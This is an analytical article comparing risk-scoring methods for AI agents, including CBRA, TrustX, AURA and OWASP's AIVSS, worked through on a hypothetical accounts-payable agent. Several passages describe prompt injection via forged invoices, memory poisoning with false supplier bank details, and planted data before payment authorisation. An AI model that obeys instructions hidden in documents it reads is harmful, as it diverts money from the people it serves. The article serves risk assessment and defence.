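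The score can also stay the same despite a real improvement. Suppose the company lowered the agent's approval limit from €5,000 to €1,000. The most the agent could pay out without review on an ordinary day would fall from €1 million to €200,000. It would still take bounded actions in a live payment system, so its ratings would probably stay the same and the score would remain 36. If the company instead had a clerk approve every payment, the score would halve to 18, even if the clerk never read the invoices.

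The four factors also overlap. The Cloud Security Alliance defines impact radius as the maximum plausible harm "given the permissions and autonomy you granted". An assessor who follows that definition has already counted permissions and autonomy, and the formula then multiplies by them again. If requiring approval for every payment lowered both autonomy and impact radius to 1, the score would fall from 36 to 9, a 75% reduction from one change. The score can still be useful for ranking agents, but the overlap is a good reason not to read a 75% lower score as 75% less risk.

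Multiplication, unlike addition, reflects the fact that some properties are dangerous mainly in combination. For example, wide permissions matter more when an agent can use them without asking. However, the product doesn't show which properties were rated high. Ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 3 give 18, and so do 3, 3, 2 and 1, although the first agent could do wide damage and the second has a small impact radius. The Cloud Security Alliance recognises this and tells companies to keep the four ratings, with a reason for each.

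### From a product to a tier

CBRA has three tiers but no cut-off scores for them, so an assessor has to compare the agent with written descriptions. One medium-risk example, an agent that negotiates with suppliers and orders stock for a retailer, is quite similar to the accounts-payable agent. The retail agent could lose the company money, but managers could step in and correct its course. A trading algorithm at a major bank is high-risk because it could damage the bank's finances or disrupt markets. By this comparison, the accounts-payable agent is medium-risk, though the assessor doesn't use its score of 36 to decide the tier.

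Gamut's *ACRS*, the documentation of a commercial product that multiplies four very similar ratings, does give cut-offs. Medium risk starts at 9 and high risk at 37. Four ratings from 1 to 3 can produce only 15 different scores, and the next one above 36 is 54. With a score of 36, the accounts-payable agent would be at the top of the medium band, and raising its autonomy or impact radius by one step would make it high-risk.

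With those cut-offs, only five of the 81 possible combinations of ratings are high-risk. An agent needs at least three 3s and a fourth rating of at least 2. A trial agent might have full access to a company's live systems, act without approval and be able to do enormous harm, but have nobody depending on it yet. Gamut rates dependence by how hard it would be to keep working safely if the AI failed or was withdrawn, so this agent could get a 1 for dependence. Its score would then be 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which is medium. A company that multiplies the ratings should check agents like this separately, because people are most likely to grant wide access in a hurry during trials.

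### Taking the maximum: the TrustX classification

The TrustX classification avoids that problem with a rule that one high rating is enough. Liu and colleagues rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. The table gives the two ends of each scale and illustrative ratings for the accounts-payable agent.

| Dimension | Rated 1 | Rated 3 | Accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | No real-time oversight | 2 |
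| Decision scope | Decisions within one task | Enterprise-wide decisions | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 2 |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Full authority to execute transactions | 3 |
| System reach | One internal system | Cross-domain or third-party systems | 2 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small scope | The whole enterprise or the public | 2 |
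| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 3 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 3 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | No accumulation of data | Accumulation across sessions, or by inference | 3 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external paths | 2 |

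The ratings add up to 26, an average of 2.17. The tier depends on the following rule:

- An agent is low-risk if every rating is 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- It is medium-risk if its highest rating is 2 or the average is at least 1.5.
- It is high-risk if any rating is 3, or if it has the highest of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels.

The accounts-payable agent has four 3s, so it is high-risk. A team of agents gets the tier of its riskiest member.

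The average never separates low-risk agents from medium-risk ones, although Liu and colleagues say it does. If every rating is 1, the average is 1, so the condition that it must be below 1.5 is always met. If the average is at least 1.5, at least one rating must be 2 or more, which already rules out the low tier. Deleting both mentions of the average would not change any agent's tier. Liu and colleagues' own example of a coding assistant that only suggests code has an average of 1.17, but it is medium-risk because it has two ratings of 2.

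The low tier is therefore almost unreachable. Remembering a conversation until it ends or reading internal documents is enough to score a 2. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score, four are high-risk and three are medium-risk. If they wanted the average to matter, they could let an agent with a few 2s stay in the low tier as long as its average was below 1.5. The three medium-risk examples would then become low-risk.

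The high tier is very easy to reach. Twelve ratings from 1 to 3 allow 531,441 combinations, of which one has only 1s and 4,095 have a highest rating of 2. The other 99.2% contain at least one 3, which makes them high-risk. Real agents don't have random ratings, so this doesn't predict how many will be high-risk. If a company applied the "any 3" rule to four ratings, 65 of the 81 combinations would be high-risk, compared with five if it multiplied the ratings and used Gamut's cut-offs.

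### Whether the maximum is too strict

Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their rule will discourage useful products. They mention ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high risk and which they say has made clinical work much more efficient. Their main reply is that "no amount of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk property". They also argue that early warning gives developers time to build in safeguards, and that products built to governance standards are more likely to survive once those standards become law.

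The main reply is convincing for some dimensions. A payment to a fraudster is just as hard to recover when the agent works alone and makes only local decisions. Liu and colleagues' decision-support system is also a good example. It averages 1.42 but may handle regulated medical or financial data, and the average would hide the one property a regulator would ask about.

The maximum rule is less convincing for persistence. An assistant that remembers its user's preferred font for years gets a 3, which puts it in the top tier with surgical robots. The rule assumes that a 3 means about the same amount of danger on all twelve dimensions, and the scales don't support that. Still, the maximum suits ordinal ratings better than a product does, because it uses only their order.

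Partial improvements also leave the tier unchanged under this rule. If the company erased the accounts-payable agent's memory after each session, persistence and aggregation risk would both fall to 2. A false note about a supplier's bank could no longer divert a month of payments, but the agent would still be high-risk because two other scores would still be 3. To reach the medium tier, the company would also have to limit the agent to drafting payments and have staff send them. The company should therefore record the total as well as the tier, since the total would fall from 26 to 24 after the first change and to about 22 after the second.

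Liu and colleagues don't apply their own scale consistently to payments. They describe transaction agents as systems that execute purchases, payments and claims, but they give their typical example a 1 for action authority, which means read-only or advisory, and rate its actions fully reversible. The example totals 15, which puts it in the medium tier. Giving it a 3 for action authority, as their scale requires, would have made it high-risk. A company that copied the example for its accounts-payable agent would therefore get a lower tier than one that filled in the form. Liu and colleagues do warn that medium is arguably the lowest tier any customer-facing transaction agent should have, and they tell users to score their own system rather than rely on its type.

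### Adding with weights

A weighted sum lets a company decide how much each property counts. The simplest version, proposed in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), rates four properties from 1 to 3: autonomy, reversibility, blast radius and how fast the system's decision policy changes. Each institution chooses weights that add up to 1, and a score of 2.5 or more triggers extra controls.

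Suppose the accounts-payable agent gets 2 for autonomy, 3 for reversibility (3 being hardest to reverse), 2 for blast radius and 1 for policy change. With equal weights, it scores 2.0 and gets no extra controls. The low rating for policy change has offset the high rating for irreversible payments, which is what Liu and colleagues object to. The company could put more weight on reversibility, but with the rest split equally, that weight would have to be at least 62.5% for the score to reach 2.5. It would be simpler to have a rule about irreversible actions than to use a weight that high.

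The Degree of Autonomy score, which Narayanan and Nagaraj designed for financial institutions, is more elaborate. It combines a product with a weighted sum:

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

Impact runs from 1 to 10. An agent that only retrieves information gets 1, one whose recommendations go to a person with real authority gets 5, and one that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation gets 10. The business that owns the agent sets this rating. The chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it, which is sensible because the business usually wants its agent approved.

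Autonomy is scored from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score is the sum of the weights of all the agent's tools.

| Kind of tool | Weight | Accounts-payable agent's tools | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 | Mailbox, supplier list, ledger, stored notes | 2.0 |
| Reads external data | 1.0 | None | 0.0 |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 | Drafting a payment | 2.5 |
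| Makes irreversible changes | 5.0 | Executing a payment | 5.0 |
| Tool score | | | 9.5 |

The formula caps the tool score at 20, which makes the highest possible result 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. Agents scoring at least 28.5 (75% of the maximum) are in tier 1, the riskiest. Those scoring at least 15.2 (40%) are in tier 2, and the rest are in tier 3.

The accounts-payable agent escalates large payments and makes the others unreviewed, so its autonomy is 4. With an impact of 7, it scores:

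R = 0.6 × (7 × 4) + 0.4 × 9.5 = 16.8 + 3.8 = 20.6

That puts it in tier 2. The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are somewhat misleading, because the two parts have different maxima. Impact and autonomy can contribute up to 30 points and tools only 8, so the split at the top of the scale is 79% to 21%. The tool that sends money adds 2 points to the accounts-payable agent's score. It affects the score mainly through impact, which the assessor has to judge without a formula.

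### Can the number of tools change a tier?

The cap on the tool score keeps an agent from scoring high just because it has many low-risk tools. Narayanan and Nagaraj first consider a simpler formula that adds impact × autonomy to an uncapped tool score. In their simulated bank, an agent that indexes documents has an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 tools that only read internal data. Under the simpler formula it would score 2 + 30 = 32, which is higher than the scores of three tier 2 agents, including the one that values collateral. With the cap and the weights, it scores 1.2 + 8 = 9.2 and stays in tier 3.

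They also claim to have proved that "tool breadth alone can never lift an agent's tier", because tools contribute at most 8 points and an agent needs 15.2 to reach tier 2. This proves only that an agent can't reach tier 2 on its tool points alone, so extra tools might still lift an agent that was already close to a tier threshold.

An agent with an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 3 gets 0.6 × 15 = 9 points from those two factors. The table shows what happens to its score as the company adds tools that only read internal data.

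| Read-only internal tools | Tool score | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.0 | 3 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 3 |
| 31 | 15.5 | 15.2 | 2 |
| 40 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 2 |

The thirty-first tool moves the agent from tier 3 to tier 2, although its impact and autonomy haven't changed and all its tools are read-only. The same can happen to any agent whose impact multiplied by autonomy is between 12 and 25. Read-only tools can also move an agent from tier 2 to tier 1. An agent with an impact of 9 and an autonomy of 4 starts with 21.6 points, and 35 read-only tools would raise its score to 28.6.

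Tools often decide the tier in the simulated bank, too. Seven of its 17 agents would be one tier lower if their tool scores were zero. One of them, the agent that reports the bank's capital, gets 24 points from impact and autonomy and another 5 from its tools. These seven cases show that the tool score has much more influence on tiers than the claimed proof suggests. The number of tools may not be responsible, though, because a few dangerous tools can produce the same score as many harmless ones.

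The accounts-payable agent is not affected. Its impact and autonomy give it 16.8 points, enough for tier 2 without any tools, and the maximum tool score would raise it only to 24.8.

The number of tools may sometimes matter. An agent that can read 40 internal databases could combine their contents into something far more sensitive than any one of them. But the formula would give the same tool score to an agent with 40 ways of reading one database. A company that wants to keep the number of tools out of the score could count only one tool of each kind. The tool score could then never exceed 9, and the agent with 40 read-only tools would get 0.5 for them and stay in tier 3.

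### High impact with human approval

A more serious weakness is that agents needing approval for everything can never leave tier 3, whatever tools the bank gives them. Such an agent has an autonomy of 1, so even with an impact of 10 it gets only 6 points from the first part of the formula. The maximum tool score adds 8, for a total of 14, but tier 2 starts at 15.2.

Narayanan and Nagaraj illustrate an impact of 10 with an agent that acts without human confirmation, but an autonomy of 1 means that someone confirms every action, so a strict assessor might never give both ratings to the same agent. But a lower impact only reduces the score further, so any agent whose actions all need approval is in the lowest tier, including one that prepares €50 million transfers for a clerk who approves them without looking.

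The following scores for the accounts-payable agent show how much the result depends on the form of oversight. They keep the agent's impact at 7 and its tool score at 9.5.

| Autonomy | Oversight | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A clerk approves every payment | 8.0 | 3 |
| 2 | Payments go out after a delay unless a clerk objects | 12.2 | 3 |
| 3 | A clerk reviews the day's payments afterwards | 16.4 | 2 |
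| 4 | The agent escalates exceptions only | 20.6 | 2 |
| 5 | Nobody reviews individual payments | 24.8 | 2 |

The step from 3 to 2 needs the most attention because the company could weaken its control over large payments and still get a better score. If it replaced its €5,000 approval rule with a four-hour delay on all payments, the agent would drop from tier 2 to tier 3. But a €50,000 payment requested on a Friday evening could then go out before anyone saw the request, whereas the old rule would have held it until a clerk approved it.

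A bank could deal with most of this by borrowing from the TrustX approach and adding a minimum tier. For example, it could put any agent that can start an irreversible payment above a set amount in at least tier 2, however closely people are supposed to supervise it. The formula would still rank the other agents, and a clerk's approval could no longer put the most consequential agents in the same tier as a program that updates a dashboard.

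## Scoring a single action or a single flaw

A score for the whole agent does not distinguish between the accounts-payable agent's 200 daily payments. A €40 payment to the stationery supplier and a €4,900 payment to a bank account nobody has seen before both come from a tier 2 agent. The company can use the tier to decide how closely to watch the agent in general, but not which payment to stop. Nor can the security team use it to decide which flaw to fix first, though the team may know of ten and have time to fix one this week. Some methods therefore score a single action the agent is about to take, or a single flaw an attacker could use.

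### AURA: scoring an action before it runs

*AURA* (Agent Autonomy Risk Assessment; Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) presents a method for scoring the risk of an agent's actions. A company can use it through a web page before deployment, or build it into the agent to check actions as they come up. A language model works out the context of the action, such as whether a website is trusted, and chooses the dimensions along which the action could do harm. It then scores each dimension from 0 to 1, and people can correct the result.

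Each dimension has a weight. If a dimension applies in several contexts, its score is a weighted average across them. The overall score is:

score = 100 × (sum of weight × dimension score) ÷ (sum of weights)

Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the result between 0 and 100, whatever weights the company uses. With the paper's sample thresholds, the agent may carry out an action that scores below 30. From 30 to 60, the safeguards depend on how the risk is distributed, and a person decides at 60 or above.

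Suppose the accounts-payable agent is about to send €4,900 to a supplier's new bank account. With invented scores and one context per dimension, the calculation is:

| Dimension | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Irreversibility | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Lack of consent | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.70 |

The payment scores 70, so a clerk has to decide whether it goes out. This improves on the company's existing rule, which would have let any payment below €5,000 go out without review.

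The result depends heavily on the weights. If privacy had a weight of 0.5 and the other two had 0.25 each, the same payment would score 57.5 and might never reach the clerk. Satta Chiris and Mishra describe several ways of setting weights, including equal ones, but don't test which works best. Under their sample thresholds, an action scoring 60 or more goes to a person, but one of their standard safeguards blocks it.

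### What the average hides

Suppose a payment raises no concerns about privacy or consent but is certain to cause an irreversible loss. Its scores are 0, 1 and 0, and with the original weights the total is 50. The payment is therefore medium-risk, and the sample thresholds don't require anyone to look at it.

AURA partly corrects for this with a second measure, the variance, which is the weighted average of the squared differences between each score and the overall average. It is 0 when all the scores are equal. An optional concentration coefficient multiplies the square root of the variance by 200 to give a number from 0 to 100.

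| Scores for privacy, irreversibility and consent | Overall score | Variance | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.9, 0.6 | 70 | 0.045 | 42 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 50 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 50 | 0.25 | 100 |

The certain loss has the highest possible concentration, which clearly separates it from a payment with three middling scores. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend reviewing the outliers when an action has a low score and a high variance. They also list variance among the possible triggers for human review, but they don't say how high it has to be. The measure also can't distinguish the certain loss from the last payment in the table, which is easy to reverse, so someone has to look at the separate scores.

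The variance is less useful when the dangerous dimension has a small weight. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest, as an example, giving 50% of the weight to core dimensions, 40% to those specific to the field and 10% to those specific to the action. They chose the core dimensions by comparing 11 governance frameworks, in which accountability, transparency and fairness appeared most often. Fairness has little to do with whether a payment can be recovered. If irreversibility were the only action-specific dimension, it would have a weight of 10%. A payment that scored 1 for irreversibility and 0.2 for everything else would total 28, so the agent could send it without asking. Its concentration would be 48, only slightly more than the 42 of the ordinary payment in the table.

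A better solution is a fixed rule that overrides the score, which AURA allows. One of the paper's examples escalates an action if its legal risk is medium or its overall risk is high. The accounts-payable agent could escalate any payment to a bank account that staff haven't checked. A rule to escalate anything irreversible would be too broad, because it would send the clerk nearly all 200 payments.

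### Memory and the handover to a person

Scoring every action from scratch takes time and money, so AURA stores past actions with their scores and safeguards, and searches them when a new action comes up. If it finds an exact match, it reuses the old score. If it finds a near match, it recalculates only the parts where the context differs. An action with no close match gets a full assessment.

Reusing stored scores suits accounts payable, where most invoices resemble last month's, but a fraudster would try to exploit that resemblance. A €3,200 payment to a regular supplier looks like dozens of earlier ones even if the bank account is new. If the stored context includes the account number, the software should treat the payment as a near match and score the difference. But the fraudulent payment gets the same low score as honest ones if the action is stored only as "pay a regular supplier's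 invoice".

AURA prompts a person for help when the variance is high, the memory holds few similar cases, scores from different contexts conflict, or a stored instruction requires it. The person answers open questions, such as which risk matters most, and AURA updates the score and the memory with the answers. People can also inspect, change or delete anything in the memory.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that signs its user up for websites. The agent is about to submit personal data to an untrusted site for a user whose identity is unverified. Consent scores 0.80, autonomy 0.72 and reversibility 0.55. The overall score is 0.58 (variance 0.07), or 58 on the 100-point scale, two points short of the top band. The agent therefore pauses, asks which email address to use and verifies the user before submitting the form.

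If the user keeps approving sign-ups after a notification, the agent can start submitting low-risk ones by itself. This is convenient for newsletters, but in accounts payable, a clerk who carelessly approves requests could lead the agent to process similar ones without asking.

Satta Chiris and Mishra report no accuracy measurements for AURA. Under the heading "Observed Value", they write that it reduces unintended registrations and data leaks, but they give no figures for either. They also review evidence that language models give different answers to equivalent questions, and conclude that models alone can't assess risk reliably in most contexts. The software includes a command for comparing its results with labelled examples, so a company could test it on a year of past payments, including every known fraud, before using the scores to make decisions.

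### AIVSS: scoring a flaw

OWASP's AIVSS scores a flaw, such as an agent's tendency to obey instructions hidden in emails. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and no later version had appeared by early December.

AIVSS builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. An assessor answers questions about how an attacker could reach the flaw, what access the attack requires, whether someone other than the attacker has to act, and how much damage would follow. OWASP explains in version 0.5 of AIVSS that the calculator assigns the combination of answers to a group of similar ones and looks up the score experts gave that group. It then lowers the score if the flaw is less severe than the worst in its group.

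CVSS 4.0, the current version, has 270 such groups. It rates damage to the system containing the flaw separately from damage to other systems, which is useful for agents because they usually connect to several systems. But *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) points out that CVSS does not measure how easily someone can hijack an agent's instructions or how much worse a flaw becomes when an agent combines several abilities.

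To cover this, OWASP adds ten factors, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The table summarises their definitions and gives example ratings for the accounts-payable agent.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is always involved | Acts alone only in non-critical or test work | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Some can make changes, within tight limits | Broad tools with high authority | 0.5 |
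| Natural language | Structured inputs only | Used for questions and look-ups | Directly drives plans and tool use | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Fixed rules | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
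| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 1 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on different roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex networks of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own instructions or settings | Can alter its tools or write and run code | 0 |
| Factor sum | | | | 5.0 |

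The formula uses the factor sum to fill part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × factor sum ÷ 10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack and 0.50 if no attack is known. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because attacks written in ordinary language are easy to copy. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones, which must be tested and consistently enforced. Scores are medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0.

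### A prompt-injection flaw in the accounts-payable agent

Suppose the agent sometimes treats text in an invoice as an instruction, so a forged email can redirect a payment. The flaw has an invented CVSS score of 7.0, and researchers have demonstrated the attack. Without safeguards, the result is:

AIVSS = (7.0 + 3.0 × 0.5 × 0.97) × 1.00 = 8.455, which rounds to 8.5

The company could respond in several ways.

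| Change | Factor sum | Mitigation factor | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 1.00 | 8.5 | High |
| A clerk approves every payment | 4.0 | 1.00 | 8.2 | High |
| An ordinary program extracts the invoice fields, and the model sees no free text | 4.0 | 1.00 | 8.2 | High |
| The agent keeps no memory | 4.0 | 1.00 | 8.2 | High |
| Partial mitigation | 5.0 | 0.83 | 7.0 | High |
| Strong mitigation | 5.0 | 0.67 | 5.7 | Medium |

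All ten factors count equally, whatever the flaw. Human approval of every payment lowers the score by only 0.3, which seems about right if the clerk doesn't read the invoices but far too little if the clerk does. Extracting the fields with ordinary code would stop the hidden instruction from reaching the model, yet it lowers the score no more than deleting the memory does, even though deleting the memory would leave a forged email just as dangerous.

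The same control can also produce different scores depending on where the assessor counts it. The score is 8.2 if the clerk's approval counts as lower autonomy, 5.7 if it counts as strong mitigation, and 5.5 if it counts as both. An assessor could even lower the CVSS score, because the attack now needs another person to act. OWASP lists more human oversight among the ways to constrain an agent, which suggests counting the approval as lower autonomy but doesn't rule out the other options. A company has to choose one and use it for every agent.

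Multiplying by 0.67 lowers the score from 8.5 to 5.7, which is below the flaw's CVSS score, although OWASP calls that score the "baseline risk floor". One could defend this by treating 8.5 as inherent risk and 5.7 as residual risk, since the CVSS base score, like the 8.5, doesn't reflect a company's own safeguards. But the multiplication also caps the score of any flaw with strong mitigation at 6.7, so even one that gives an attacker complete control of a company's systems is rated medium. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it when companies report how well their safeguards work.

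### Why high scores barely move and low ones jump

OWASP works through one invented case for each of its ten core risks and names the factors that matter most for each risk. In every case, it assumes a demonstrated attack and no mitigation.

| Risk | Most important factors | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | Autonomy, tools, language | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | Tools, identity, persistence | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
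| Cascading failures | Autonomy, multi-agent, non-determinism, opacity | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Orchestration exploitation | Autonomy, identity, multi-agent, context | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | Identity, opacity, language | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Memory and context manipulation | Persistence, context, opacity | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Insecure interaction with critical systems | Autonomy, tools, context, self-modification | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
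| Supply chain | All, especially autonomy, tools, self-modification | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | Opacity, identity, non-determinism | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | Language, autonomy, non-determinism, context | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The lists of important factors don't enter the formula, but they help in choosing a remedy. For a prompt-injection flaw, which belongs in the last row, the list includes language but not persistence, so the company should extract the invoice fields before considering whether to delete the agent's memory.

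Each factor can close only part of the gap between a flaw's CVSS score and 10, so it adds less to flaws that already score high. Raising one factor from 0 to 1 adds 0.77 points to a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1, 0.29 at 7.0 and 0.06 at 9.4. In the tool misuse case, nine points of agentic factors add only 0.5 to the score. In the goal manipulation case, where an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers, 6.5 points of agentic factors add 5.0, which is most of the total score.

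This is partly reasonable at the top of the scale, because a flaw that already lets an attacker take over a system can't be much worse in an agent. But it also means the factors can't help a company choose between critical flaws. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 gets 9.4 in a program with none of the ten properties and 10.0 in an agent with all of them. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent.

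Scoring the ten cases this way removes most of their differences. Their CVSS scores fall into all four bands, while seven of their AIVSS scores are critical and three are high. The factors can "significantly reshuffle" the order of flaws, as OWASP writes, but in its own cases cascading failures and identity impersonation are the only two flaws with different CVSS scores that swap places.

The large increases at the bottom have a better justification. A short piece of text may do little technical damage and still persuade an agent to send money, and CVSS was not built to rate that. When the agentic factors supply most of a score, OWASP recommends that the company constrain the agent before working on the flaw. This is good advice for prompt injection, which has no complete fix, but bad advice for an ordinary bug that a programmer could remove in an hour.

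The score can reflect the agent far more than the flaw. Suppose the accounts-payable agent also has a trivial flaw that shows outsiders which version of the software it runs, with a CVSS score of 1.0. If the assessor reuses the agent's factor sum of 5.0 and the default threat multiplier of 0.97, the flaw scores 5.4, which is medium. With those two inputs and no mitigation, no flaw in this agent could score below 4.9. If the assessor counts only the factors that make this flaw worse, the sum might be 0, which would give a score of 1.0.

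OWASP's instructions support both readings. The definitions in the factor table describe the agent, but OWASP calls the result specific to the vulnerability. In the supply chain case, it also rates natural language 0 because the attack works through code. Counting only the relevant factors makes more sense, because otherwise many harmless bugs in one powerful agent could rank above a serious bug elsewhere.

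The CVSS score of 2.1 in the goal manipulation case is also doubtful. OWASP counts the attacker's own conversation with the assistant as user interaction, but in CVSS that term covers only participation by someone other than the attacker. Correcting this error would raise the CVSS score, so the agentic factors would account for less of the total.

### The same flaws under the earlier formula

Version 0.5, from 2025, averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. It covered largely the same ten scenarios, so readers can separate the effect of the new formula from that of new ratings.

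| Scenario | CVSS in both versions | Factor sum, 0.5 and 0.8 | Version 0.5 score | Old ratings in the new formula | Version 0.8 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 1.0 and 6.5 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| Memory and context manipulation | 5.8 | 6.0 and 7.5 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | 2.1 | 4.0 and 6.5 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The new formula accounts for most of the increase in the supply chain and memory cases and about half of it in the goal manipulation case. It corrects an obvious fault in the old formula, which gave a medium score to a flaw that let an attacker take over the whole machine, only because the attack made little use of the agent's abilities.

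The change in ratings is harder to explain. In the supply chain case, an attacker hides malicious code in a software library that the agent uses. The project first rated the agentic factors at 1.0 out of 10, reasoning that the agent's abilities did not significantly worsen the attack. It later rated them at 6.5. Natural language had replaced goal-driven planning in the list of factors, but both are rated 0 in this case, so the replacement does not explain the increase. The scale's designers produced ratings 5.5 points apart for one scenario, so two assessors in the same company probably could too.

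The old formula is still in use. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026) applied version 0.5 to 48 threats against the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's standard for letting agents pay on a user's behalf. Eight reached the high band in at least one of the set-ups examined.

One of the eight threats closely resembles a forged invoice. An attacker plants misleading information that the agent reads before anyone signs the payment authorisation, so a valid signature approves a purchase the user did not want. Aviv and colleagues gave this threat a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5, for a total of 7.2. In another threat, someone reuses a valid authorisation. Its CVSS score was 8.9, and it scored 6.3 for a single agent and 6.7 for a team that could use the authorisation several times at once.

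With the same inputs, version 0.8 would give 9.4 for the misleading information and 9.3 and 9.4 for the reused authorisation. All three scores would be critical, and the difference between the scores for one agent and a team would shrink from 0.4 to 0.1. A company that used version 0.8 to score a flaw in its accounts-payable agent at 8.5 might compare that with the old scores in this example and conclude that its flaw was worse than any of them, even though the old formula would have given it 5.8.

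## Whether the scores measure risk

Two versions of AIVSS can give the same flaw very different scores, and different methods also give different results for the accounts-payable agent. The table shows the agent's results, first when only payments above €5,000 need approval and then when a clerk approves every payment.

| Method | With the €5,000 limit | With every payment approved |
|---|---|---|
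| CBRA | 36, medium | 18, medium |
| TrustX classification | High, ratings total 26 | High, ratings total 25 |
| Degree of Autonomy score | 20.6, tier 2 | 8.0, tier 3 |
| Agency-risk index | 0.36, semi-agentic | 0.31, semi-agentic |
| AURA, for one €4,900 payment to a new account | 70, a person decides | 70, a person decides |
| AIVSS, for the prompt-injection flaw | 8.5, high | 8.2, high |

How much safer the agent appears under the new rule depends on which score a finance director uses. The Degree of Autonomy score falls by 61%, the CBRA score halves, and the AIVSS score hardly changes.

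These results differ because each method uses autonomy differently. The Degree of Autonomy score multiplies autonomy by impact, so going from level 4 to level 1 removes 12.6 points. In AIVSS, autonomy is one of ten equal factors, so removing it barely changes the result. The TrustX tier stays high because the agent still has full authority to execute transactions. An assessor might lower the authority rating because a clerk now gives final approval, but the agent would still score 3 for long-term memory, irreversible payments and accumulated data. AURA's score is meant to determine whether a person should review a payment, so it comes before the approval and doesn't depend on it.

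The methods therefore measure different things, so a company can't use one result to check another. The Degree of Autonomy score describes how much harm an agent could do under the oversight the company has written down. The TrustX tier shows whether any single property is bad enough to call for the strictest controls, and an AIVSS score describes one flaw.

The most important fact here is how many bad payments the clerk catches. None of the six includes it, so the scores are the same whether the clerk reads every invoice or none.

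### Adding and multiplying ordinal ratings

Any numbers that keep the levels of an ordinal scale in the same order describe them equally well. A simple way to check a formula is therefore to renumber the levels and see whether the ranking it produces changes.

CBRA's ranking of agents often depends on how its three levels are numbered. With the levels numbered 1, 2 and 3, the accounts-payable agent scores 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36. The trial agent described earlier, which has wide access and no approval step but nobody depending on it, scores 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If the levels were numbered 1, 2 and 5, the order would reverse, with the accounts-payable agent scoring 100 and the trial agent 125. The Cloud Security Alliance defines the levels in words and doesn't claim that a 3 is three times as dangerous as a 1, so nothing in its method favours one numbering over the other.

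If one agent is rated at least as high as another on all four factors, and higher on at least one, it gets the higher product however the scales are numbered, provided the numbers are positive. This is true of 1,215 of the 3,240 possible pairs of different rating combinations, or 37.5%. For the other 62.5%, renumbering one or more of the scales could reverse the order. Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them has the same problem.

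OWASP warns in its AIVSS guidance that the step from 5.0 to 6.0 doesn't represent the same difference in harm or financial loss as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. It tells users not to average scores across findings, because an average of ordinal values "has no meaningful interpretation". The same objection applies to the AIVSS formula, which averages ordinal values when it adds ten ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1 and divides the sum by 10.

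To avoid false precision, OWASP suggests comparing flaws by severity band. But a small difference in score can then change a flaw's band, while scores as far apart as 7.0 and 8.9 count as equivalent. With partial mitigation, the accounts-payable agent's flaw scores 7.0, which is high. Lowering any one of the agent's factors by half a step would bring the score to 6.9, which is medium.

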